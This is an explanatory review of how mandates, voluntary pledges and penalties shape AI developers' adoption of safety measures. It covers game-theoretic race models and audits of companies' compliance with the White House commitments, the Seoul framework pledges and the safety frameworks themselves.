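# How laws, voluntary pledges and scandals change the adoption of AI safety measures

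## What it means to adopt a safety measure, and how models predict adoption

Safety measures in artificial intelligence (AI) are costly practices that developers use to try to lower the risk from their systems. A company may test a model for dangerous abilities before release, protect the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) from thieves who could copy and run them, or pay an outside auditor to check its controls. Some developers adopt these measures because a law requires them, some because they have pledged to, and some because they fear an accident or a scandal. Researchers who study adoption ask why a company competing to be first would spend money on safety, and what makes it stop.

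The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, describes a market failure that discourages developers from paying for safety. Much of the harm from an AI system falls on people who neither built it nor bought it, as when somebody uses an image generator to make sexual pictures of a stranger. The developer therefore does not bear all the harm from leaving a risk in place, but it pays for safety measures, which also take time. A company that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to a rival that releases sooner.

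Self-interest partly explains why companies adopt safety measures even when doing so slows them down. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may first affect its developers and their immediate users. It adds that users' trust affects how far and how fast AI spreads. Whether such motives outweigh the disadvantages of delay depends partly on what rivals do, so most theoretical work on adoption uses game theory.

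### Signing, complying and lowering risk

Adoption, or uptake, is the share of developers that take up a given safety measure or commitment. A developer that signs a pledge to let outsiders test each new model has adopted that commitment, even before any testing takes place. Compliance means doing what a law or one's own pledge requires, which in this case is giving outsiders each new model to test. Symbolic compliance is a visible sign of compliance without a matching reduction in risk. For example, the developer might publish a page about its external testing programme but give testers only two days with an early version of the model. Testing reduces risk only if the testers find a problem and the developer acts on it.

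In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders "red-team" their models, or attack them in search of weaknesses. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, found no explicit rule on how the results should affect the decision to release a model. They also found it unclear whether outside experts would test the final version or an earlier one that further training might change. A company could therefore keep its promise and still release the same model on the same day as it would have without the testing. The commitments also covered only future models more powerful than those already available, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* pointed out, so signing required no change to any product then on sale.

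Conversely, a developer that signs nothing may still test thoroughly, but signatures are the easiest thing to count. Twelve companies published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, which is a policy on which capabilities the developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. For instance, a company might promise tighter security and live monitoring of use if a model could help novices build a biological weapon. But Bengio and colleagues report that there are few outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks, because most frameworks are recent, companies disclose little and no standard external audit exists. There is even less evidence that the practices reduce harm.

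### Mandates, pledges and mixtures

A mandate is a legal requirement with penalties behind it, such as the European Union's AI Act. A voluntary pledge is a public commitment that no law required the company to make. In a mixed form, a law gives force to a voluntary code or to a company's own policy. Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is a guide to meeting duties that the AI Act imposes on them either way. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, places legal transparency requirements on the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves.

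An official document can set out safety measures without making them mandatory. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gives federal agencies instructions and deadlines, but developers can choose whether to let the government assess their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The text expressly rules out a compulsory licence or clearance, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is also a pledge, though more detailed than its 2023 predecessor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers: technical controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports.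 Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each signatory has considerable freedom to decide what counts as compliance.

Predicting adoption under these legal forms depends on which developers each one exposes to sanctions. A sanction is any loss that regulators, competitors or customers impose for unsafe conduct or a broken pledge. A mandate exposes every developer the law covers, while a pledge exposes only those that signed it, and the company least willing to comply can decline to sign. When a law holds each company to its own framework, the developer with the strictest framework is the most exposed, which gives companies a reason to write vague ones.

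### A small model of adoption

In a simple model, a large number of developers each decide whether to buy an outside audit that costs 2 units. Every audit makes an industry-wide disaster a little less likely, which benefits all developers, audited or not. If x is the share of developers that buy an audit, each developer gains 5x. A developer's payoff, which is its gain minus any audit cost, is 5x − 2 with an audit and 5x without one.

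A developer saves 2 by skipping the audit whatever the others do, even though each would end with 3 if all adopted it and 0 if none did. Benefiting from others' safety efforts without paying for one's own is called free-riding. An equilibrium is a level of adoption at which no developer gains by changing its own behaviour, and the only one in this example is zero.

If customers shun unaudited companies, they may do so more as audits become common, since an unaudited company then stands out. If this loss is 4x, the payoff without an audit drops to 5x − 4x, and the advantage of adopting becomes 4x − 2. The advantage is negative when fewer than half of companies have adopted, so adoption shrinks towards zero, and positive when more than half have, so adoption grows until every company has an audit. The share at which the direction changes, here one half, is called the tipping point. Two industries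 with identical costs and customers could end at opposite extremes because one began at 45% adoption and the other at 55%. This is called path dependence, meaning that the level of adoption depends on past levels as well as present incentives. A fine of 1 on every unaudited company would lower the tipping point to one quarter, and a fine above 2 would remove it, because adopting would then be worthwhile even for a company acting alone.

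All this assumes that the sanction grows with adoption, which may not be true. An audit could be most valuable while few companies have one, because it lets a company market itself as the careful one. If that marketing gain is 3(1 − x) and customers impose no other loss, the advantage of adopting is 1 − 3x, and adoption settles at one third of companies. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, describes such equilibria as mixtures in which every strategy earns the same on average, so several types can persist together.

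### How adoption spreads by imitation

An equilibrium is a state in which companies' choices stop changing, and modelers also need to explain how companies reach it. Evolutionary game theory offers an explanation that requires little sophistication from the companies. John Maynard Smith and George Price developed the theory in 1973 to explain contests between animals, and economists and computer scientists have since applied it to people and firms. In a model of AI companies based on this theory, a developer occasionally compares its payoff with that of another developer picked at random. If the other made a different choice and is doing better, the first may copy that choice, and it is more likely to do so when the gap in payoffs is larger.

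The mathematics follows directly. A developer without an audit happens to look at one with an audit with probability (1 − x)x. The opposite meeting, in which an adopter looks at a non-adopter, has the same probability. The payoff gap decides in which direction the copying goes. Written as a rate of change over time, this is the replicator equation:

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × [payoff of adopting − payoff of not adopting]

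In the example with a tipping point, the bracket equals 4x − 2. At 60% adoption the rate is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.1, so adoption rises at roughly ten percentage points per unit of time, where the unit is however long companies take to review their practices. At 40%, adoption falls at the same rate. Near 0% or 100%, x(1 − x) is close to zero and adoption changes slowly, because almost every company that a company could look at is already doing the same thing.

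If nobody has adopted, the equation keeps x at zero even when an audit would benefit a company, since there is no adopter to copy. The first adopter has to start for some other reason. More generally, *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes rules of conduct as spreading through social learning or appearing by chance, instead of reaching everybody at once. A government that persuades a few companies to start may therefore raise adoption by more than those few, since others can then copy them.

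*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for the idea that developers watch each other. Players chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and a rival's choice in the previous round strongly predicted a player's own next choice. Reacting to one rival's conduct is not quite the same as copying whoever earns most. The estimated effect of a higher private risk of disaster was towards safer play, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

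### What such models leave out

The replicator equation assumes a very large population, as Han notes, but frontier AI has few leading developers. Seven companies made the first White House commitments, and six signed the accord of 2026. In a group of six, one company changing its decision moves x by 17 percentage points, which can push the group past a tipping point in a day. Free-riding is also weaker in small groups. With N developers, one more audit raises x by 1/N and returns 5/N to the company that paid for it. If there were two developers, each would get back 2.5 from an audit that costs 2, so both would adopt without a sanction. With three, the return falls to 1.67, which is less than the audit costs, so each would have a reason to free-ride. For finite groups, researchers replace the smooth equation with a random process. Han's study of a race to develop AI uses such a process with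 100 teams, still far more than the real number of leading developers.

The variable x also gives every company equal weight. If five of six companies adopt a measure and the sixth has the most capable model, adoption is 83%, but most of the danger may remain.

In models of imitation, developers consider only what others earn now, but real companies employ people to read draft laws and can act before the law changes. A developer may adopt a safety measure this year because it expects a mandate next year, or drop one before an expected repeal.

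Companies also try to change the rules they face. *Trust or Check?* (2026), which models AI users and developers, leaves this out, because it treats regulation as part of the payoffs and includes no regulator for anyone to lobby. The White House had invited executives to a 21 May signing of what became the June 2026 executive order, but called it off after what Lennett describes as an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser. Trump's stated reason, quoted in Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026), was that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a nearly identical text twelve days later, so the campaign seems to have achieved little more than a delay.

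The numbers in the example above are invented, and real ones are scarce. Han warns that data on the risks and gains of unsafe conduct are usually missing early in a technology's life, when regulators most want them. These models can show whether a tipping point is possible and which direction a fine would move it, but they cannot yet locate it for AI audits. Han and colleagues add that existing models mostly assume a winner-takes-all race and leave out users. They also list the effect of public scandals on developers' incentives as an open question.

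### The main instruments, July 2023 to September 2026

Bengio and colleagues describe the instruments from May 2024 to January 2026 in more detail.

- 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and transparency.
- 12 September 2023: eight more companies join, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
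- May 2024: at the AI Seoul Summit, 16 developers from several countries pledge to publish frontier safety frameworks.
- August 2024: the EU AI Act, a mandate, enters into force; its duties apply in stages.
- December 2024: 17 Chinese companies make pledges under the AI Industry Alliance of China, which updates them in 2025.
- February 2025: the G7's Hiroshima AI Process opens a framework for voluntary public reports on risk management.
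- July 2025: the EU publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, with duties of transparency on safety frameworks and incident reporting.
- January 2026: South Korea's framework act on AI takes effect, with requirements for "high-impact" systems in critical sectors.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump's executive order sets up voluntary government assessment of frontier models before release.
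- 29 September 2026: Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

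## The development race, and pledges that carry a penalty

The tipping point in the audit example came from invented numbers. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead derives payoffs from a race in which the first team to finish takes a large prize and skipping safety precautions makes a team faster. When the race is short, only the speed gained by skipping precautions and an unsafe team's chance of losing everything in an accident matter much. The same group has since used the model to compare rules that punish all unsafe conduct with pledges under which only signatories can be penalized.

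### How the race works

Two teams compete to dominate a field through AI. Finishing takes W steps of development, and in each round a team either follows safety precautions or skips them. A safe team advances one step per round and pays a cost c. An unsafe team pays nothing and advances s steps, where s is greater than 1. If W is 100 and s is 1.5, an unsafe team finishes in 67 rounds and a safe team in 100.

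In each round, the two teams also divide a market worth b in proportion to their speed. The team that finishes first takes a prize B, and teams that finish together split it. An unsafe team may have an accident that wipes out all its gains. The probability is p_r if the team skips precautions in every round and half of p_r if it skips them half the time. A safe team has no accidents.

In the simplest version, a team is either always safe or always unsafe. With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, a team earns the following in each round, not counting the prize or the accident risk.

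| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| Unsafe team | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

An unsafe team earns more in every round whatever its rival does. Two unsafe teams also earn more than two safe ones, because neither pays for precautions. The only reason for caution is the risk of an accident, which affects the payoffs once the prize is added. If p = 1 − p_r is the chance of avoiding an accident, B = 10,000 and W = 100, the average payoff per round over the whole race is as follows.

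| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | B/(2W) + 1 = 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe team | p × (sB/W + 2.4) = 152.4p | p × (sB/(2W) + 2) = 77p |

The speed s multiplies the prize in the lower row because an unsafe team finishes in W/s rounds, which raises its prize per round. A safe team with an unsafe rival never wins and gets only its small income from the market.

### Three levels of risk

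In the model, a race is short when the prize divided by the number of rounds (B/W) is far larger than the income from a single round (b). Here B/W is 100 and b is 4, so b and c make little difference. If we drop them and measure earnings in units of B/(2W), two safe teams earn 1 each and two unsafe teams earn ps each. When an unsafe team races a safe one, the unsafe team earns 2ps and the safe team earns 0.

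When every team takes risks, prizes arrive s times as fast, but only a fraction p of them survive. The teams are therefore better off all being safe than all taking risks if ps < 1, or equivalently if p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Whether safety spreads depends on whether safe teams earn more than unsafe ones, because teams copy the higher earners. If half of all teams are safe and rivals meet at random, a safe team earns 1/2 on average and an unsafe team earns 3ps/2. Safe teams therefore earn more if 1 > 3ps, or equivalently if p_r > 1 − 1/(3s). Game theorists call the practice that earns more in this even mixture risk-dominant. In a large population, it is also the practice more likely to spread from a single team to all the others.

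At s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78, and they divide the possible levels of risk into three zones.

- Compliance zone, p_r above 0.78: safety is better for the teams collectively, and it prevails in the long run.
- Dilemma zone, p_r between 0.33 and 0.78: safety is collectively better, but unsafe development prevails.
- Innovation zone, p_r below 0.33: unsafe development prevails and is also collectively better for the teams.

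At p_r = 0.6, for example, each team earns 51 if all are safe and 31 if all are unsafe. But an unsafe team with a safe rival earns 61, so safe teams have a reason to switch until every team is unsafe and earns 31. In this model, a regulator has a reason to step in only in the dilemma zone.

A 78% chance of losing everything is extreme for a commercial project, and a smaller speed advantage hardly lowers that figure. At s = 1.1, the formulas give a dilemma zone from 0.09 to 0.70. Even a 10% advantage leads teams to skip safety measures over most of the range of risk, because the faster team takes the whole prize however narrow its lead.

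More competitors make matters worse, because one unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones. For N teams, Han and colleagues replace the upper threshold with 1 − 1/(s × N × H), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. The lower threshold does not change. With s = 1.5, the upper threshold is 0.94 for five teams, and the formula gives 0.95 for six, the number of companies that signed the White House accord.

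In a short race, starting out safe and then copying the rival's previous move leaves the thresholds unchanged, although this strategy often sustains cooperation in other repeated games. The team that starts safe is half a step behind after the first round and never catches up.

It does matter in a long race, where income from each round outweighs the prize. With b = 4, c = 1 and no monitoring, conditional safety prevails above p_r = 0.25, although risk-taking is collectively better up to 0.5. Han and colleagues conclude that governments may need to encourage risk-taking in slow races. However, their payoff table assigns no accident risk to a conditionally safe team after it has switched to unsafe development. If that team ran the same risk as its rival, safety would prevail only above 0.5, the same point at which risk-taking stops being collectively better.

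### Why safety cannot spread from almost nothing

The zones describe which practice prevails over a very long time. The tipping point is a different quantity, and it follows from the same payoffs by a short calculation that neglects b and c. Let x be the share of safe teams. A safe team wins half a prize when it meets another safe team and nothing otherwise, so it earns x on average. An unsafe team earns 2psx + ps(1 − x), which simplifies to ps(1 + x). The two are equal at

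x* = ps/(1 − ps)

The tipping point lies below 100% only if ps is less than 1/2, which at s = 1.5 means that p_r must exceed 0.67.

| Accident risk p_r (s = 1.5) | Tipping point |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | none: unsafe teams do better at any level of adoption |
| 0.7 | 0.82 |
| 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 |

Including b and c changes the last two values only slightly, to 0.42 and 0.17. The dilemma zone in the table has two parts. Safety cannot survive between 0.33 and 0.67, even if every team starts with it, but it can survive between 0.67 and 0.78 if adoption is already high.

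In this calculation, safety cannot spread from near zero unless an accident is certain. When x is close to zero, a safe team nearly always meets an unsafe rival and earns nothing, while unsafe teams earn ps. At p_r = 0.9, nine in ten unsafe teams lose everything, but unsafe teams still earn more on average than a safe team that never wins.

This seems to contradict the claim that safety prevails above 0.78, but that claim is a long-run forecast. Teams in the simulations occasionally change practice at random, so the population can cross the tipping point by luck, though this could take an extremely long time. With 100 teams, p_r = 0.8 and an imitation strength of 0.1, as in the original study, the payoffs give a lone safe team less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of converting all the others. A lone unsafe team is even less likely to convert a safe population, so the forecast favours safety.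 For a real industry, the initial level of adoption matters much more than this forecast, including after a mandate is repealed or perceived risk falls.

The tipping point also depends on what happens to the prize after an accident. In the payoff table, the prize is lost and the safe rival does not receive it. If the safe rival did receive it, a lone safe team would earn 2p_r and its unsafe rivals ps. At s = 1.5, safety could then spread from almost no adoption whenever p_r exceeded 0.43. At p_r = 0.6, adoption would settle at three quarters instead of collapsing. Adoption therefore depends heavily on whether customers would move to a careful developer after a rival's disaster or turn away from the whole industry.

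The team that finishes second may also earn something. Han and colleagues argue in their 2026 review that AI development need not be winner-takes-all, and mention consortia for shared safety benchmarks, joint red-teaming and the Windfall Clause, a proposal to share extraordinary AI profits widely. If a safe team that came second to an unsafe one still earned a quarter of B, there would be no tipping point. Safety would spread from any starting point if p_r were above 0.67, and from none if p_r were below it.

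### Punishing every unsafe team

Speed decides the race in this model, so the natural sanction is to slow a team down. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) adds a safe team that punishes any rival that skipped precautions in the previous round. Punishment takes effort, so it slows both the rival and the punisher somewhat. In practice, the safe team might report misconduct to the authorities or the press, or refuse to collaborate.

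Suppose punishing an unsafe team cuts that team's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's own speed from 1 to 0.7, starting in the second round. The punisher then finishes after about 142 rounds and takes the prize, while the unsafe team would need 198. Such punishment is useful in the dilemma zone, where unsafe development would otherwise prevail.

In the innovation zone, punishment does harm, at least to the teams. At p_r = 0.1, they would earn 69 each if all were unsafe and 51 if all were safe. But an unsafe team that meets a punisher loses the race and earns less than 2 per round, while the punisher earns about 70. Punishers therefore take over, and every team earns about a quarter less than if all were unsafe. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. In their simulations, it occurs when punishment sets the punisher back little and the punished team a lot.

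A regulator who knew p_r and s could avoid the problem by punishing unsafe conduct only above the lower threshold. But data on both are scarce early in a technology's development, and the technology is hard to control once people use it widely. This is called the Collingridge dilemma.

A team could instead reward a safe rival by helping it move faster, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff, though this would slow the team itself. If the help adds 3 to the rival's speed and takes 1.5 from the team's own, the risk at which rewarding teams beat unsafe ones falls from 0.78 to 0.44 under the study's formula. Rewarding teams stay rare, though, because other safe teams accept the help and give none. In the simulations, rewards never suppressed risk-taking in the innovation zone. In the dilemma zone, punishment worked at least as well as rewards, except when rewards slowed the giver a lot but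 were very effective. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when the level of risk is unknown, and strong sanctions for technologies known to be dangerous, such as new aircraft and medical products.

### Letting teams choose whether to be punishable

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes another way to act without knowing the risk. Before the race, each team can offer to commit to safety in every round, and the agreement holds only if both teams offer. A team that breaks the agreement faces a penalty, but one that never signed can skip precautions without penalty. Teams can follow one of five strategies, given here with the paper's abbreviations in brackets.

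- A safe signer (AS-in) offers to commit. It develops safely if the rival commits too and unsafely if not. It never punishes.
- A punishing signer (PS) does the same, but also slows down a rival that commits and then cheats.
- A cheat (AU-in) commits and then skips precautions anyway.
- A safe non-signer (AS-out) refuses to commit but always develops safely.
- An open risk-taker (AU-out) refuses to commit and always skips precautions.

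Safe signers free-ride on punishing signers, since both benefit when cheating brings no advantage but only punishing signers lose speed by punishing. In a second version of the model, an outside institution such as the European Union or the United Nations imposes the penalty. This removes the need for punishing signers and leaves four strategies.

Committing also lowers a team's payoff by ε each round, because signers give up other options. The parameters listed with the results don't include a value for ε, so it is unclear how large ε could be before teams stop committing.

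Leaving ε aside, two punishing signers keep their agreement and earn 51 each. If either team is an open risk-taker, there is no agreement, so both skip precautions and earn 77p each. Signing therefore gives the higher payoff when 51 > 77p, which is exactly when safety is collectively better. At p_r = 0.6 the payoffs are 51 and 31, so signers spread. At p_r = 0.1 they are 51 and 69, so open risk-takers spread, and nobody has grounds to punish them. A rule that punishes all unsafe conduct would have stopped them. The arrangement can thus lead teams to the collectively better choice without a regulator estimating the risk.

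The commitment also nearly removes the tipping point. In the original race, a lone safe team loses to every unsafe rival, but a lone signer matches its rivals' speed and gives up only ε. If signers give up ε in every race and ε equals 1, the same as the cost of safety, they do better than open risk-takers at p_r = 0.6 once they make up about 5% of the population.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 teams with b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000. Punishment lowered a cheat's speed by 1 and the punisher's own speed by either 0.3 or 1. In both cases, open risk-takers dominated at low risk, signers who punished cheats dominated in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and safe non-signers dominated at higher risk. Some cheats survived when punishers lost as much speed as the cheats they punished. The results held when imitation was ten times weaker or stronger.

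They compared this with a version in which teams cannot opt out, which they interpret as a compulsory safety rule. When punishment was severe but took little from the punisher, the compulsory version suppressed risk-taking across much of the innovation zone, and the voluntary version did not. At p_r = 0.6, the voluntary version had less unsafe development for most strengths of punishment. At 0.75 and 0.9, safe development dominated in both versions. The institutional version gave similar results. Lowering its penalty from 1 to 0.5 reduced over-regulation but left more unsafe development in the dilemma zone.

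*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares the three regimes: no sanctions, sanctions for all unsafe conduct, and sanctions only for broken commitments. Only the last reduces unsafe development in the dilemma zone without interfering in the innovation zone.

### Where the argument is weak

In the model, a punisher always learns what its rival did in the previous round, but real developers can hide skipped precautions. Suppose an authority catches only a fraction d of cheats and takes away everything those cheats earned. A cheat facing an honest signer then expects 2ps(1 − d), compared with 1 for honesty. At s = 1.5, the authority must catch 44% of cheats to deter cheating if the accident risk p_r is 0.4, and 17% if it is 0.6. Above 0.67, the risk alone deters cheating. Enforcement therefore matters most when the risk is moderate.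 Catching 44% of breaches would be hard with so few outside assessments of AI developers' conduct.

The word "voluntary" can also mislead, because teams choose whether to sign but are bound by the penalty once they do. Han and colleagues describe the arrangement as closer to enforceable law than to a code of conduct. They regard the penalty as essential and expect that a global race would need an international institution to apply it. Their results support pledges such as the White House commitments only to the extent that somebody punishes breaches.

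Signers promise to take precautions only if their rival also signs. If the rival refuses, they skip precautions, and this threat makes refusal unprofitable in the dilemma zone. A company that stayed safe against an unsafe non-signer would lose, as in the original race. The model covers only agreements between two teams, and larger ones remain for future work. If the same rule applied to six companies, a single refusal would release the other five from their pledge to take precautions.

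Refusing to sign is harmless in the innovation zone only if outsiders do not bear much of the risk. Han and colleagues defend this assumption by contrasting AI with climate change, where the risk is collective. Their original study tested accidents that also hurt the rival, and the thresholds for a short race stayed the same. But this test shows little about public harm, because a safe team that is losing the race has almost nothing to lose.

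The model can be extended to include outsiders by supposing that they lose h times as much as the company in an accident. Risk-taking is then better for companies and outsiders combined only if p_r is below (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h). At s = 1.5, this limit falls from 0.33 to 0.17 if outsiders lose as much as the company, and to 0.03 if they lose nine times as much. The companies' own payoffs do not change, so open risk-takers would still spread at any risk up to 0.33. Outsiders may also gain from earlier products, which would raise the limit. But for accidents that mostly harm the public, the freedom to refuse becomes the scheme's weak point, and a compulsory rule looks better than it does in the simulations.

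Whether the innovation zone exists depends on how one counts payoffs. The model averages them over rounds, so a prize that arrives after 67 rounds is worth about 50% more than one that arrives after 100. If it counted payoffs per race instead, two unsafe teams would share the same prize as two safe ones but would sometimes lose it, so safety would be collectively better at almost any level of risk. Over-regulation is therefore a serious worry where speed has value in itself, as with a medicine that saves lives sooner, but less of a worry where companies race mainly to take customers from each other.

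Compulsory rules can also fail by being too weak or badly aimed. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. If the law sets a minimum safety investment for the adapting company, the original developer may invest less and rely on the other company's investment, which can reduce overall safety. In the same model, better-designed rules raise safety and leave both companies better off. This weakens the argument that voluntary commitments are the only alternative to bad regulation, because lawmakers could improve the rules instead.

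Experiments with human players have so far given the thresholds little support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested 338 online participants in pairs, using the same payoffs per round and the same speed advantage of 1.5. The maximum accident risk was 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. In theory, unsafe play should win at the two lower levels, and at 0.9 players should start safe and then copy their rival. In practice, the amount of unsafe play did not differ significantly between 0.6 and 0.9. Players who had fallen behind tended to take more risks, and those who began unsafely tended to continue, although the researchers had not planned these analyses.

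An evolutionary model matched the players' choices best when it assumed that success only weakly influenced what others copied and that random changes were frequent. With that much noise, the boundaries between zones are no longer sharp. However, the thresholds describe where choices eventually settle as players learn which practice works better, and the races lasted only nine rounds on average, which gave players little time to learn.

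## How far AI companies have kept their voluntary pledges

In the commitment model, companies keep a pledge because they would lose something by breaking it. The White House commitments of 2023 included no penalty for breaking them and no way to detect violations. If the model is right, companies should have kept mainly the promises that were already in their interest.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024.

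### Scoring the White House commitments

The eight commitments are too vague to score directly, so Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from their wording. The red-teaming commitment, for example, became three indicators: whether a company red-teams its own models, whether it brings in outsiders to do so, and whether the tests cover every risk the commitment lists. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it did what the indicator describes.

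Wang and colleagues scored AI companies on how far they had kept their voluntary pledges, and the average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17% and zeros for 11 of the 16. (The paper's results table shows 23% because it lists full marks for Palantir, which scored zero according to the text.) Companies did best on watermarks and other marks of origin for AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, but many earned those points only because they make no models that generate sound or images. The eight that do averaged 84%.

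The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. The first group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both had over 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business was already closer to the commitments. Inflection's result fits that suspicion, since it signed with the first group in July 2023 but scored only 37%. The other six early signatories are also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of advanced AI. The scores therefore cannot separate the effects of signing early, joining the forum and being a leading developer.

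### What public evidence can show

A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its model weights well but not disclose how, to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could be harmful, but they think the other companies could disclose more, because at least one company publicly met each indicator on weight security. They also note that the pledge made little sense for signatories that mostly do not develop models.

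A point can overstate compliance too. The researchers used only evidence the companies wrote themselves, with no leaks, press reports or outside analysis. They also credited helpful steps even when a company's other actions worked against the same goal. Meta's partnerships with child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although Wang and colleagues write that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers were stricter about claims that lacked detail. Salesforce received no point for its bug bounty, a scheme that pays people who report flaws, because it did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

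The study measured how closely companies' published conduct matched the commitments in 2024. Its larger limitation is that it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed, so it can't show how much the commitments changed that conduct. OpenAI, for example, might have earned most of its 83% without making any pledge.

### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

The pledge to publish a safety framework is much easier to check. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish one by February 2025, and four more signed later. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12, which implies that only about five had one at the start of the year. xAI published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of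 placeholders. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher) reports that a fuller version came in August, six months late.

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six of the other eight: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. By elimination, the remaining two are IBM and Samsung. The count was still 12 in March 2026 (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). By then California law required large developers to publish frameworks, so any frameworks published later are weaker evidence of the strength of voluntary pledges.

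The 12 include all the leading American developers but none of the three Chinese signatories. Zhang and colleagues also cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations.

The Seoul text also contains a far more demanding promise. Each company pledged to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep a model's risk below them. How strict this promise is depends on the thresholds, which the companies define in their own frameworks.

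### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI graded the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, and gave a firm promise a higher score than a statement that the company "may consider" a step.

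Anthropic's safety framework scored 34% and OpenAI's 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, though SaferAI had helped to write its framework. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field. But a framework that matched the best existing score on every criterion would reach 54%, so most companies could improve their scores substantially by adopting commitments their rivals have already made.

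The frameworks describe decision procedures better than they define risk limits. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for describing how the company decides whether to develop or release a model. None reached 25% for defining the most risk the company would accept, because they use words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition. A company with no clear limit can follow its procedure and still release almost any model. Outsiders would also struggle to catch a breach, because seven frameworks scored zero on internal audit and none commits the company to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

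These scores are based on companies' documents, and a company may do more or less than it commits to in writing. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the safety document that its framework had led readers to expect. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds for cyberattack ability in xAI's draft framework, and that the final framework, published the next month, omitted them.

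In July, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, published the most recent independent grades of companies' actual practice in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Expert reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Companies tended to do best on sharing information, where Anthropic got a B+. They did worst on preparing for existential risks, where no grade was higher than a D+. Meta's overall grade had risen since the previous edition, in winter 2025, while those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen.

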